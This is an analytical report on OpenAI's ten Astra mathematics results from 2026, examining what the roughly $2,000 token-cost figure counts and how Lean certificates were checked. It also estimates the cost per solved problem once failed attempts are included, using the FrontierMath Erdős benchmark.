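# The compute cost and autonomy of OpenAI's ten Astra mathematics results

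## What OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026

On 1 August 2026, the AI company OpenAI published proofs of results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal version of Astra, a large language model that the company had not yet released, produced the proofs. In its announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI wrote that each result either resolves a long-standing problem or makes substantial progress on one, and that the search cost roughly $2,000 for all ten.

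On the same page, OpenAI cites a precedent from May 2026, when another of its unreleased models disproved a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about unit distances. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number could grow only barely faster than $n$. The model used algebraic number theory to build arrangements with more pairs than that, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told The Washington Post (2026) that a general model, not one fine-tuned for mathematics, found the solution without human input. Thomas Bloom, who runs an online catalogue of Erdős's problems, called the August results "big news" and ranked them above the May result, according to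 The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*.

OpenAI also officially used the name Astra for the first time in the August announcement, for what it described as its next major model. The public could read the proofs that day, but OpenAI did not release the model that had found them until 3 September 2026. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organizations and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers.

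### The ten results

The manuscript has one chapter for each result, in this order.

1. Sphere packing. What fraction of $n$-dimensional space can equal balls fill without overlapping? Astra proved that for large $n$ the fraction is at most about $2^{-0.6044n}$, which is the best limit that a standard technique, the Cohn–Elkies linear program, can deliver. Nobody had improved the general upper bound since 1978, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

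2. Binary and spherical codes. A binary code is a set of strings of $n$ zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in at least $d$ places, so that a receiver can correct errors in transmission. The question is how many strings such a set can hold. Astra lowered the upper limit by an exponential factor, and did the same for well-separated points on a high-dimensional sphere. The binary limit dated from 1977, as Barg (2026) notes in *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds*.

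3. Non-sofic groups. A group is the mathematical description of a set of symmetries, and it is sofic if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can imitate it as closely as one likes. Are all groups sofic? Astra found one that is not, the unit group of an object named the binary Leavitt algebra. Fournier-Facio (2026), in *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, traces the question to Mikhail Gromov in 1999 and Benjamin Weiss in 2000.

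4. Connes's rigidity conjecture. Alain Connes conjectured in 1980 that, within a certain rigid class of groups, an associated algebra of operators (the von Neumann algebra) identifies the group it came from. Astra constructed infinitely many different groups in that class that all share one algebra, so the conjecture is false.

5. Circuit bounds for the permanent. The permanent of an $n \times n$ table of numbers is the same sum of products as the determinant, but with every sign positive. How many additions and multiplications does it take to compute? Astra proved that circuits without division need on the order of $n^2 \log\log n$ operations. For formulas, which cannot reuse an intermediate result, the bound is of order $n^4/\log n$.

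6. Quantum parallel repetition. Two players who cannot talk, but who share entangled particles, answer a referee's questions. If even their best strategy sometimes loses, does their chance of winning many copies of the game at once shrink exponentially? Astra proved that it does, for every finite game of this kind. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had proved a slower, polynomial decay in 2016 and left the exponential version open, as Yuen recalls in remarks that thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

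7. The closest vector problem. Given a regular grid of points in $n$ dimensions and one further point, find the grid point nearest to it. How hard is it to get even roughly close? Astra proved that coming within a factor of $n^{1/400}$ of the shortest distance is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The problem bears on encryption schemes that use such grids.

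8. Ehrhart's volume conjecture. Take a convex body whose centre of mass is the only point with whole-number coordinates in its interior. How large can it be? Astra proved the conjectured answer, $(n+1)^n/n!$, in every dimension. In the plane that comes to an area of 4.5.

9. Multicolor Ramsey numbers. Link every pair in a set of points and give each link one of $k$ colours. How many points does it take before a triangle in a single colour becomes unavoidable? Astra proved that the number grows faster than any exponential in $k$. Steiner (2026), in *Multicolor Ramsey numbers of odd cycles are superexponential*, gives the bound as $k^{k/3-o(k)}$, where $o(k)$ stands for a term that becomes negligible beside $k$. This settles number 183 in the catalogue of Erdős's problems.

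10. Extremal number conjectures. How many links can a network of $n$ points have if it must avoid a given pattern? The compactness conjecture, which *Combinatorial theorems relative to sparse sets* (2026) states precisely, held that banning a finite list of patterns lowers this maximum by no more than a constant factor below what the most restrictive pattern on the list already imposes. The degeneracy conjecture put a ceiling on the maximum for certain sparse patterns. Astra found counterexamples to both, which settles Erdős problems 146 and 180.

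Some of these results settle a question completely, while others improve a bound that may be improved further. The non-sofic group and the counterexamples to Connes and Erdős answer yes-or-no questions, and the Ehrhart formula is exact. The other results are bounds, and two of them improve on earlier limits by factors that look tiny. A table of $n^2$ numbers already forces a circuit to handle $n^2$ inputs, so the circuit bound adds only a factor of $\log\log n$, which is a little above 4 (in base 2) when $n$ is a million. The factor $n^{1/400}$ in the closest vector result reaches 2 only when $n$ is $2^{400}$, a number with 121 digits. Theorists care about such results because they show that the quantity grows at all, and because a first proof can usually be sharpened. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that a paper by Z. Song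 soon raised the exponent in the closest vector result from 1/400 to anything below 1/8.

### What came with the announcement

Alongside the list, OpenAI published a 249-page collection of manuscripts, a formal proof of each result in the language Lean, and the model's own account of how it reached each proof. The Lean files are on the code-sharing site GitHub under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

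Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that the model reconstructed the narrations from reasoning traces, and that OpenAI published neither the traces nor the prompts. Outsiders can therefore check the mathematics in great detail, but they can check very little of the process behind it. They cannot use the release to replay a search or count its tokens.

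OpenAI has also changed the text since the first day. After mathematicians objected, it softened its wording on how little progress others had made on these problems, as Scientific American reported in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

### What a Lean certificate establishes

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and Lean expands the code into a complete chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the axioms and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. The check is the same whoever wrote the code, so nobody has to trust Astra to accept that the proofs are valid.

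An author can undermine a Lean proof, deliberately or by mistake, by leaving a gap marked with the word "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the hard part, or hand some of the checking to the compiler, a much larger piece of software than the kernel. The Italian technology company noze, in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), examined the ten main files and found none of these three problems. The project's metadata list only the standard axioms of Lean's mathematical library. The word "sorry" appears elsewhere in the repository, in a folder of exercises for re-checking the proofs with a second, independent kernel, where the gaps are deliberate.

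The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. If the Lean definition of "sofic" differed slightly from Gromov's, the kernel would accept a flawless proof about the wrong property. A specialist has to compare the Lean definitions with the intended ones. OpenAI made this easier by listing the exact name and file of each main theorem in the repository's index. By noze's count there are twelve, so a reader who wants to check the translation can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

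The certificate does not establish that a proof is novel. A valid proof may rest on an idea someone else published years earlier, and the kernel has no access to the literature.

Human readers have to supply the rest, and they have begun to. Sienicki and Sienicki reviewed 18 written assessments of the ten chapters and found no confirmed mathematical error in a main result. They organized the reviewing project themselves, so this is not an outside verdict, and some chapters had only one assessment. In the most instructive case, an early audit wrongly reported a reversed condition in the quantum chapter. The manuscript used a bar over a symbol to indicate failure, but the software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the formula the audit checked referred to success instead.

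Some criticism concerned the proofs' readability rather than their validity. One reviewer of the Ehrhart chapter asked for a major revision because several analytic steps were too compressed for a person to follow. The quantum proof extends work by Yuen, who complained that the write-up devotes pages to routine set-up and then introduces its central idea without comment. Yuen presumed the proof was correct because of the Lean version, but added that this version "doesn't give me any understanding".

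Other mathematicians have built on the proofs, though. Within three days of the announcement, Steiner had adapted the Ramsey construction from triangles to longer odd cycles. Fournier-Facio used the central technical criterion from the non-sofic proof to obtain a different family of examples that involves no Leavitt algebra. Neither paper is a line-by-line check, but specialists must have understood the arguments at least in part to reuse them within weeks.

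### Tokens, prices and training

The $2,000 figure is a price for tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, each about a short word or part of one. Companies charge by the million tokens for access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's software send text to a model and receive text back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the release page from September, lists $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. At that rate, 100,000 tokens of output cost $5.

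Astra had no public price on 1 August. OpenAI calculated its cost figure by applying the API rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it was already selling, to the tokens Astra used. Those rates are what customers pay, which may be more or less than what OpenAI spends on chips and electricity to produce the same text.

The $2,000 does not include any of the cost of training the model. During training, large numbers of specialized chips adjust the model's internal settings over a long period until it predicts text and solves practice problems well. Running the model means applying the finished settings to a question, and only running it produces the tokens that appear on a bill. The company pays for training regardless of how many problems the model later solves.

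### Three statements to examine

Three statements about how Astra reached these results need to be examined separately: that the search cost about $2,000, that the model worked largely on its own, and that it took about a week.

OpenAI's page includes the cost estimate, but not the number of tokens behind it. OpenAI wrote that its system generated the mathematical arguments, and that people helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs. It did not describe the prompts or say whether anyone intervened during the searches. It also did not say how long the work took. The one-week figure comes from noze, which found it listed as "wall time" in the metadata of the Lean repository.

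## What the $2,000 figure counts

OpenAI wrote that the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" would come to "roughly $2,000 at Sol API rates". It published no breakdown, so outsiders have to work from the wording of that sentence and from price lists.

### Ten problems for $2,000

OpenAI placed the sentence right after introducing the ten results and wrote of a "total" for "these problems". That wording fits $2,000 for the whole set, or $200 per problem on average, much better than $2,000 for each problem. Scientific American and thezvi both took the figure to cover the whole set. Willison took OpenAI to mean that it had spent less than $2,000 "on each one", which would allow a total of up to $20,000.

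The cost per problem may have varied widely around the $200 average. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test run by the research organization Epoch AI, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave a pre-release version of Astra a set of open Erdős problems and recorded the cost of each run. Astra solved one of the problems in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271. The most expensive successful run on any problem cost $1,384. If the costs of OpenAI's searches varied as much, one or two of the ten problems could account for a large part of the $2,000.

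### Tokens "needed to find solutions"

Because OpenAI used the word "find," the natural reading is that the $2,000 figure covers only the search for a solution. That reading excludes two later steps OpenAI described, in which people and the model together turned the arguments into manuscripts and the model "afterward" formalized them in Lean.

The meaning of "needed" is less clear. Suppose OpenAI launched eight runs on Ehrhart's conjecture and one of them produced the proof. The tokens needed to find that proof could be those used in the successful run alone, or those used in all eight, since nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. OpenAI did not say which it counted.

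Including failed attempts can change the figure several times over. In Adamczewski and Bloom's experiments, Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, about which tree-shaped patterns a network must contain, in one of three attempts. The successful attempt cost $363. If the two failures cost about as much, the total was about three times that.

A long search can produce many wrong arguments that look like proofs, and someone or something has to check them. If OpenAI used more copies of the model to do this, the $2,000 figure may or may not include the cost of their tokens.

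The phrase also seems to exclude the problems that Astra failed to solve, which OpenAI has said exist.

### Sol's prices on 1 August

On 1 August, Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Cached input, which the system had recently processed and stored, cost $0.50 per million tokens. Sol's price changed three weeks after the announcement.

Two days earlier OpenAI had cut the prices of Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models in the same family. Sol's price stayed the same, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). On 21 August OpenAI cut Sol's price to a promotional rate of $4 for input and $20 for output, available at least through 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol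 now costs over 20% less* (2026), lists the old and new prices, including a drop in cached input to $0.40.

The promotional rate therefore did not apply to the $2,000. The mistake is easy to make because OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-5.6 Sol*, listed the lower prices during the promotion. Using them to convert the $2,000 into output tokens would give a count 50% too high.

OpenAI also sells Sol at several speeds. Vercel's *GPT-5.6 Sol is now 50% off a lower price* lists a slower "Flex" service at half the default price and a "Priority" service at double the default. "Sol API rates" could mean any of these, but OpenAI most likely means the default rates, since it gives no further detail.

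### How many tokens that buys

The ten results appear to have no published token count, in total or per problem. noze reported the model, software framework, wall time, axioms and review status from the Lean repository's metadata, but no token count. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, complained that neither the announcement nor the 249-page manuscript gives any information about how OpenAI got the results. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown posted that the company "didn't spend a lot on each problem", but gave no number.

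OpenAI did publish token counts for a later project. In September 2026, a different internal model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI reported using about 130 billion output tokens on that problem and about 300 billion on all the problems it attempted in the same effort, as Willison recorded.

For the ten August results, the only way to a token count is to work backwards from the price. The simplest estimate assumes that all the money went on output:

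$$\frac{\$2{,}000}{\$30 \text{ per million}} \approx 67 \text{ million tokens}$$

That is about 6.7 million tokens per problem. (At the promotional price of $20 per million tokens, the total for all ten would be 100 million.) Sol can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response, so 6.7 million would fill at least 52 responses. The internal version of Astra may have had a different limit, but if most of the money went on output, the typical search was still far longer than a single question and answer. The Navier–Stokes effort used roughly 2,000 times as many output tokens on one problem as this estimate allows for all ten.

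The real bill almost certainly included input as well. A model working as an agent writes a little, runs a tool or a calculation, reads the result and continues. At each step the software sends the model the whole history of the work so far. Most of that history is unchanged since the previous step, so the provider can reuse its earlier processing and charge the cached rate, a tenth of the normal input price. Over hundreds of steps, the cached tokens can outnumber the output many times over while adding little to the bill.

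If $I$, $C$ and $O$ are the millions of tokens of fresh input, cached input and output, then at the prices of 1 August

$$5I + 0.5C + 30O = 2{,}000.$$

Many combinations satisfy this equation. The table shows three, using splits invented for illustration. The last column gives the price of the same tokens at the rates OpenAI later set for Astra.

| Split of the $2,000 (output / fresh input / cached input) | Output tokens | All tokens | Price at Astra's rates |
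|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 67 million | 67 million | $3,330 |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 53 million | 493 million | $3,470 |
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 33 million | 1.13 billion | $3,670 |

The total number of tokens is therefore very uncertain. It could be 67 million or more than a billion, depending on how much old text the model reread. The number of output tokens is better constrained: 67 million is a ceiling at the default price, and any spending on input lowers it. (At the Flex price the ceiling would double.)

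Providers also bill separately for storing text in the cache and charge more for very long inputs, and both charges would lower the count again. According to CloudZero (2026), a company that sells software for tracking cloud spending, an Astra request with more than 272,000 input tokens costs twice as much for all its input and one and a half times as much for its output. Sol also has a long-input rate, which could have applied to a search that accumulated a long history.

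### The same tokens at Astra's price

At Astra's September prices of $10 for input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output, both kinds of input cost exactly twice as much as Sol's did on 1 August, and output cost five thirds as much. If $s$ is the share of the Sol bill that went on output, the bill at Astra's prices is larger by a factor of

$$\tfrac{5}{3}s + 2(1-s) = 2 - \tfrac{s}{3}.$$

The factor is 1.67 if all the money was spent on output, and it approaches 2 as the share spent on input grows. OpenAI's $2,000 would therefore have been between $3,330 and $4,000 at the price of the model that produced the results.

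Astra had no public price when Adamczewski and Bloom tested it, so they too estimated costs using Sol's prices, with a limit of $300 per attempt. When Astra's prices were published, they recalculated and found that it had cost 1.8 to 2.0 times as much as they had estimated. Multiplying OpenAI's $2,000 figure by the same range gives $3,600 to $4,000.

Their correction also allows a better estimate of the number of tokens. The attempts that hit the $300 limit actually cost $545 to $572, or 1.82 to 1.91 times that amount. By the formula above, output made up between 28% and 55% of the metered bill. If OpenAI's searches had a similar mix, the $2,000 paid for about 19 to 37 million output tokens, or 2 to 4 million per problem. This estimate is rough because Adamczewski and Bloom required a finished Lean proof, which means reading many files and error messages. A search for an argument in ordinary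 mathematical prose would probably spend a larger share on output.

CloudZero uses a factor of 2.5 to compare Astra with Sol, which is correct for the promotional price, since $10 is 2.5 times $4 and $50 is 2.5 times $20. OpenAI's $2,000 figure predates the promotion, so multiplying it by 2.5 to get $5,000 mixes two price lists.

Adamczewski and Bloom's results suggest that a search of this kind can cost this little. Their 14 successful Astra runs cost an average of $326 at Astra's real prices, including the Lean proof. OpenAI's average, repriced in the same way, is about $360 to $400 without a Lean proof. The problems were different, and several of the 14 runs solved the same problem, but the two sets of costs are of the same order of magnitude.

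### Why a list price is not OpenAI's cost

OpenAI ran its own model on computers that it owns or rents, so it did not pay anyone $2,000. The list price may include a substantial profit over the cost of running the model, or it may be set low to win business.

The price cuts that summer show that the price of a search can change even when the work stays the same. On 21 August, the price of tokens that had cost $2,000 at Sol's rates fell to between about $1,330 and $1,600, depending on the mix. Luna's price had fallen by roughly 80% on 30 July. Axios reported that OpenAI credited improvements in efficiency, and that cheap Chinese models were also pressing American companies to justify their prices. An outsider cannot tell how much of each cut came from lower costs and how much from competition.

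The $2,000 figure combines Astra's token count with Sol's lower price per token, a combination no customer could buy. A more capable model often needs fewer tokens for the same task, and its owner can charge more for each one. According to CloudZero, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar argument at Astra's launch, telling reporters that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the cost of a completed task.

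So $2,000 and access to Sol might not have been enough to get the ten proofs. Sol might have needed many more tokens or failed altogether. In Adamczewski and Bloom's main test, it solved none of the 68 conjectures with $300 for each, while Astra solved two.

OpenAI understandably used Sol's prices, since readers could look them up. But this made the search look about half as expensive as it would have a month later.

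### What lies outside the figure

Repricing the tokens roughly doubles the $2,000. The work that the figure omits could change the total far more.

Tokens for the write-up were probably a minor expense. A page of mathematics might take around 1,000 tokens, so the 249-page manuscript would come to about 250,000 tokens, or $7.50 of output at Sol's price. Fifty complete drafts would cost less than $400, plus the charge for input tokens. Paying the people who used the model to prepare the manuscripts will have cost much more.

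Formalization could easily have used more tokens than the search. To put a proof into Lean, the model has to supply every step that a mathematician would skip, and if the proof relies on a known theorem that isn't in Lean's library, the model has to prove that theorem too. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this can cost more than the argument itself. OpenAI gave no price for the formalization. According to the repository, as reported by noze, it also builds on two earlier human-written Lean projects about sphere packing.

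The $2,000 figure also excludes salaries. Marcus quotes an email from Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, who would be "astonished" if the staff who worked on the project had cost less than $20,000, and would not be surprised if they had cost more than $200,000. Davis was guessing, without inside information, but even his lower figure is ten times the search cost. That figure is reasonable for a project that needed highly paid specialists to choose problems, set up the runs and prepare 249 pages for publication.

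Training is probably the largest cost left out of the $2,000 figure. A company that already has a general model like Astra can reasonably ignore that cost when deciding whether to try an eleventh problem, but it should be counted when asking what it took to obtain these results. thezvi, who called the results fantastic for $2,000, added that one also has to price in "some of the costs of developing Astra".

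Mathematicians outside OpenAI spend their own time on expert checking. In May, OpenAI sent them the unit-distance proof privately, and they wrote a 19-page explanation of it. In August, OpenAI published Lean proofs, and noze found that the metadata listed their review status as "agent-reviewed". Specialists began reading afterwards. OpenAI has not included these mathematicians' hours in any costs it has published.

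## Failed attempts and the cost per solved problem

OpenAI gave Astra more problems than the ten it announced. "And yes we did try other major problems without success," Noam Brown posted after the announcement, adding that Astra had not yet solved any of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In the same post, which thezvi reprinted, Brown said that OpenAI had spent little on each problem and could push test-time compute, the computing power used to run a trained model on a question, "much further".

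Brown did not say how many problems Astra had failed to solve, which ones, or what the failed searches had cost. Willison (2026) had noticed the omission on the day of the announcement. Marcus, in *Two critical updates re*, complained that OpenAI had given "a numerator without a denominator". The count of solved problems may also be incomplete, since OpenAI described the ten results as "a selection". Any others that Astra solved would lower the average cost.

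### How failures enter the price

Anyone who wants an open problem solved has to pay for failures as well as successes, because nobody knows in advance which searches will work. The figure that matters to such a person is

$$\text{cost per solved problem} = \frac{\text{total spending on all attempts}}{\text{number of problems solved}}.$$

OpenAI's average of $200 equals the cost per solved problem only if every search succeeded or the $2,000 already includes the failures. Brown's post shows that some searches failed, and OpenAI's wording suggests that the $2,000 does not include them.

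A failed search also tends to cost more than a successful one. The model can stop as soon as it has a proof, but without one it keeps going until the money or the time runs out. Suppose a lab makes one attempt at each problem, with a spending limit of $B$. A fraction $p$ of the attempts succeed, at an average cost of $s$, and the rest run to the limit. Then

$$\text{cost per solved problem} = s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,B.$$

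The lab pays for one failed attempt per success if half its attempts succeed, nine if one in ten succeeds, and about 32 if 3% succeed. At low success rates, the successful search is only a small part of the cost per solved problem.

For the August results, $s$ is about $200, and both $B$ and $p$ are unknown. If OpenAI tried 20 problems and spent $200 on each failure, the cost per solved problem was $400. If it tried 100 problems and spent $600 on each failure, the cost per solved problem was $5,600. Both scenarios are consistent with everything OpenAI has published about the ten results.

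Brown's remark about low spending also isn't enough to determine the cost per solved problem. A small budget keeps $B$ low, but it probably lowers $p$ as well, since some of the searches OpenAI abandoned might have succeeded with more money.

### Tao's criticisms

The mathematician Terence Tao had already described this problem in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom quote him as saying that most evidence about AI and research mathematics had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". He also named four shortcomings.

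Companies announce their successes but not their failures, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. Companies also often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing power they used. They rarely publish their prompts, so a skilled mathematician may have steered the model without outsiders knowing. Part of a solution may also already exist in the literature the model learned from.

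Marcus dates Tao's lecture to 26 July, six days before OpenAI published the ten results, so Tao was not reacting to them. Three of his four complaints still apply to that release almost unchanged. OpenAI did better than usual on cost because it gave a figure, but it did not give the number of attempts.

Adamczewski and Bloom added a fifth complaint, that nobody was systematically comparing different models on the same problems, and built a test to address as many of the five as they could. Their test provides the best public evidence on what Astra's failed attempts cost.

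### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Bloom selected the conjectures for FrontierMath Erdős from the 652 problems in his catalogue that were still open in August 2026. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, and required that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The selection is a matter of taste, and Bloom admits a bias towards his own subjects. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. But he fixed the list before the test, so the results include every failure on it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes an earlier collection of open problems, likewise argues that a fixed list can supply the missing denominator, the number of problems attempted.

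Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a $300 budget and 72 hours of working time. It had to produce a complete Lean proof or disproof of the conjecture. The harness gave it a command line, a text editor, Lean and its library, other mathematical software, and a way to delegate work to subagents. The model had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A separate program checked each submission against a trusted copy of the conjecture, so a model could not get credit for proving something easier that looked similar.

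The test compared three OpenAI models (a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5) with two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5). Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, disproving problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours and proving problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then ran Astra again with different configurations and larger budgets. These runs brought the number of solved problems to five and show how much the outcome varies between attempts at the same problem.

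| Problem | Question | Astra's answer | Successful attempts | Cost and working time of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of $n$ positive whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of $2^n$? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 (27 h), $1,384 (84 h) |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece is as close to two-colourable as one likes? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 (5 h) to $271 (19 h) |
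| 126 | Add $n$ whole numbers in pairs. Does the number of primes dividing the sums always outgrow $\log n$? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 (8 h) to $249 (17 h) |
| 548 | Must a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 (20 h) |
| 571 | For every fraction $\alpha$ from 1 up to 2, is there a two-colourable pattern whose ban limits a network to about $n^\alpha$ links? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 (41 h) |

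Problem 1 is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. It goes back to 1931, when he was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem".

On 56 of the other 63 conjectures, Astra made two to five complete attempts each, 172 in total, and solved none. If the attempts were independent, 172 failures would make an average success rate above 2% unlikely. Astra succeeded on every attempt at problems 74 and 126. At first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126.

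The overall success rate is a poor guide to any one problem. Astra made roughly 200 complete attempts and succeeded in 14, or about 7%, but none of the problems it tried repeatedly had a success rate near 7%. Most were apparently too hard for it at these budgets, two were well within its ability, and three were in between. A lab that could tell these groups apart in advance would save nearly all its money. Nobody has shown how to do that reliably, so labs have to find out by making attempts that mostly fail.

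### From $233 to $44,000 per problem

The same experiment yields very different prices, depending on which attempts one counts.

| What the calculation includes | Spending | Problems solved | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, successful attempts only | $465 | 2 | $233 |
| Main run, with every attempt held to $300 | about $20,300 | 2 | about $10,100 |
| Main run, at what the tokens really cost | about $36,000 to $38,000 | 3 | about $12,000 to $13,000 |
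| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

Astra solved two long-standing problems with $465 worth of tokens, so a company that reported only the first row would be accurate. But someone who spent $465 on two conjectures picked at random from Bloom's list would almost certainly have solved neither.

The whole experiment cost nearly 140 times as much as the $1,586 total for the cheapest successful attempt on each of the five problems. That smaller sum could correctly be described as the cost of the tokens needed to find five solutions, but it excludes every other attempt. All 14 successful attempts together cost $4,566, about 2% of the total spending.

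If OpenAI's $2,000 also covers only the successful searches, the August results could have cost far more in total. The total was not necessarily 140 times higher, because OpenAI may have had far fewer failures.

Adamczewski and Bloom estimated that each solution in their main run cost roughly $10,000, dividing $300 per attempt by a 3% success rate. This is far more than $233, but they suggest it may be a modest price for an important open problem. A mathematician's salary for a few months is higher, so Astra can still be much cheaper than human work.

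### The main run cost more than $20,000

The third row of the table differs from the second because the harness calculated Astra's cost using Sol's lower prices. As a result, the attempts that reached the $300 limit actually cost $545 to $572.

The researchers corrected the scores afterwards. Astra had also disproved problem 1 in the main run, at a true cost of $405, so they removed that solution from the score and reported it with the additional attempts. The failures needed no correction, because an attempt that failed with $545 would also have failed with $300. The researchers could not undo the effect on how Astra paced its work. A tool in the harness showed the model its remaining budget, and when Astra had really spent $300, the tool showed about $160 spent. Astra paced itself by that reading and might have worked differently with the correct one.

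Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the main run at "roughly $20,000". That matches the plan, since 68 attempts at $300 come to $20,400, but it doesn't match their own correction. Of the 68 attempts, three produced proofs, for $218, $247 and $405. The other 65 cost between $545 and $572 each:

$$65 \times \$545 + \$870 \approx \$36{,}300, \qquad 65 \times \$572 + \$870 \approx \$38{,}100.$$

The run therefore cost nearly twice the stated amount at Astra's real prices. A calculation that includes that spending should also include the solution to problem 1 that it produced, which gives about $12,000 to $13,000 per solved problem. Counting only the two official solutions gives $18,000 to $19,000.

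The $220,000 total is also uncertain. According to a footnote, the paper gives all of Astra's costs at Astra's actual prices, but the $20,000 figure evidently doesn't use those prices, and the $220,000 may not either. If the $220,000 was calculated at Sol's prices, the real total was around $400,000 or more, which is $80,000 or more for each of the five solutions.

If the $220,000 figure is accurate, returns fell steeply after the main run, which found three solutions for about $37,000 in total. Two more solutions took the remaining $183,000, or about $90,000 each. Brown suggested that OpenAI could push further on the problems it failed to solve. Larger budgets and repeated attempts did find proofs that the first run had missed, but each cost several times as much as the early ones. The extra attempts followed no fixed plan, so they give only a rough idea of how costs rise.

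### Why these prices do not transfer to the August results

Bloom drew up his list after AI systems had solved some of the best-known Erdős problems. He estimated that AI had solved three to five problems of this calibre by August, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The list could not include problems 146 and 183, two of OpenAI's ten results, because they were no longer open. The test therefore measures how well Astra does on the problems that were left.

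If Bloom had made the list in July, those two problems would probably have been on it. If Astra had then solved both within the limits, it would have scored 4 out of 70, or about 6%, and the estimated cost per solved problem would have halved to around $5,000. Any estimate based on two successes is similarly sensitive to small changes in the count.

The budget in FrontierMath Erdős also had to cover the Lean proof, while OpenAI's $2,000 seems to exclude formalization. Formalization can add a lot to the cost. OpenAI's May proof about unit distances took 18 pages, but a later formalization took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because one deep theorem was missing from Lean's library. Astra may have found correct arguments for some of the 66 conjectures it failed on but reached the budget limit before it could formalize them. The test results don't distinguish these cases from those where it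 found no argument.

The test gives no credit for partial success, either. A model that halved the gap between the known bounds on some quantity would score zero, although OpenAI's August list could include such a result. OpenAI also chose its own problems. It may have picked ones its mathematicians thought were ready to be solved, which would raise the success rate, but it tried at least some of the Millennium Prize problems, which would lower it.

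Success rates from other projects vary so much that applying one to the August results would be guesswork. Liu reports that Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved four of 700 open Erdős problems on its own. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research, which they had proved but not published, and an internal OpenAI model got about five of them right. The rates range from under 1% to about 50%, but the models and the difficulty of the problems both differed.

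Most of these differences suggest that the August results cost less per solved problem than the $10,000 in FrontierMath Erdős. At an average of $200 per search, OpenAI would have had to try 500 problems to reach that figure for ten results. Two months later, the company reported trying 4,000 problems, so 500 is less implausible than it might have seemed in August.

### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model other than Astra, on problems across mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and had used it for the Navier–Stokes result in September. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of results, and this time OpenAI disclosed how many problems the model had attempted, which was about 4,000. Dent (2026)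 reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

AGMAI, an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, and set out how they should release results if they continued. OpenAI continued, but drew on the group's advice about the release. The details it then published included the number of problems attempted, summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and an estimate of the computing power used.

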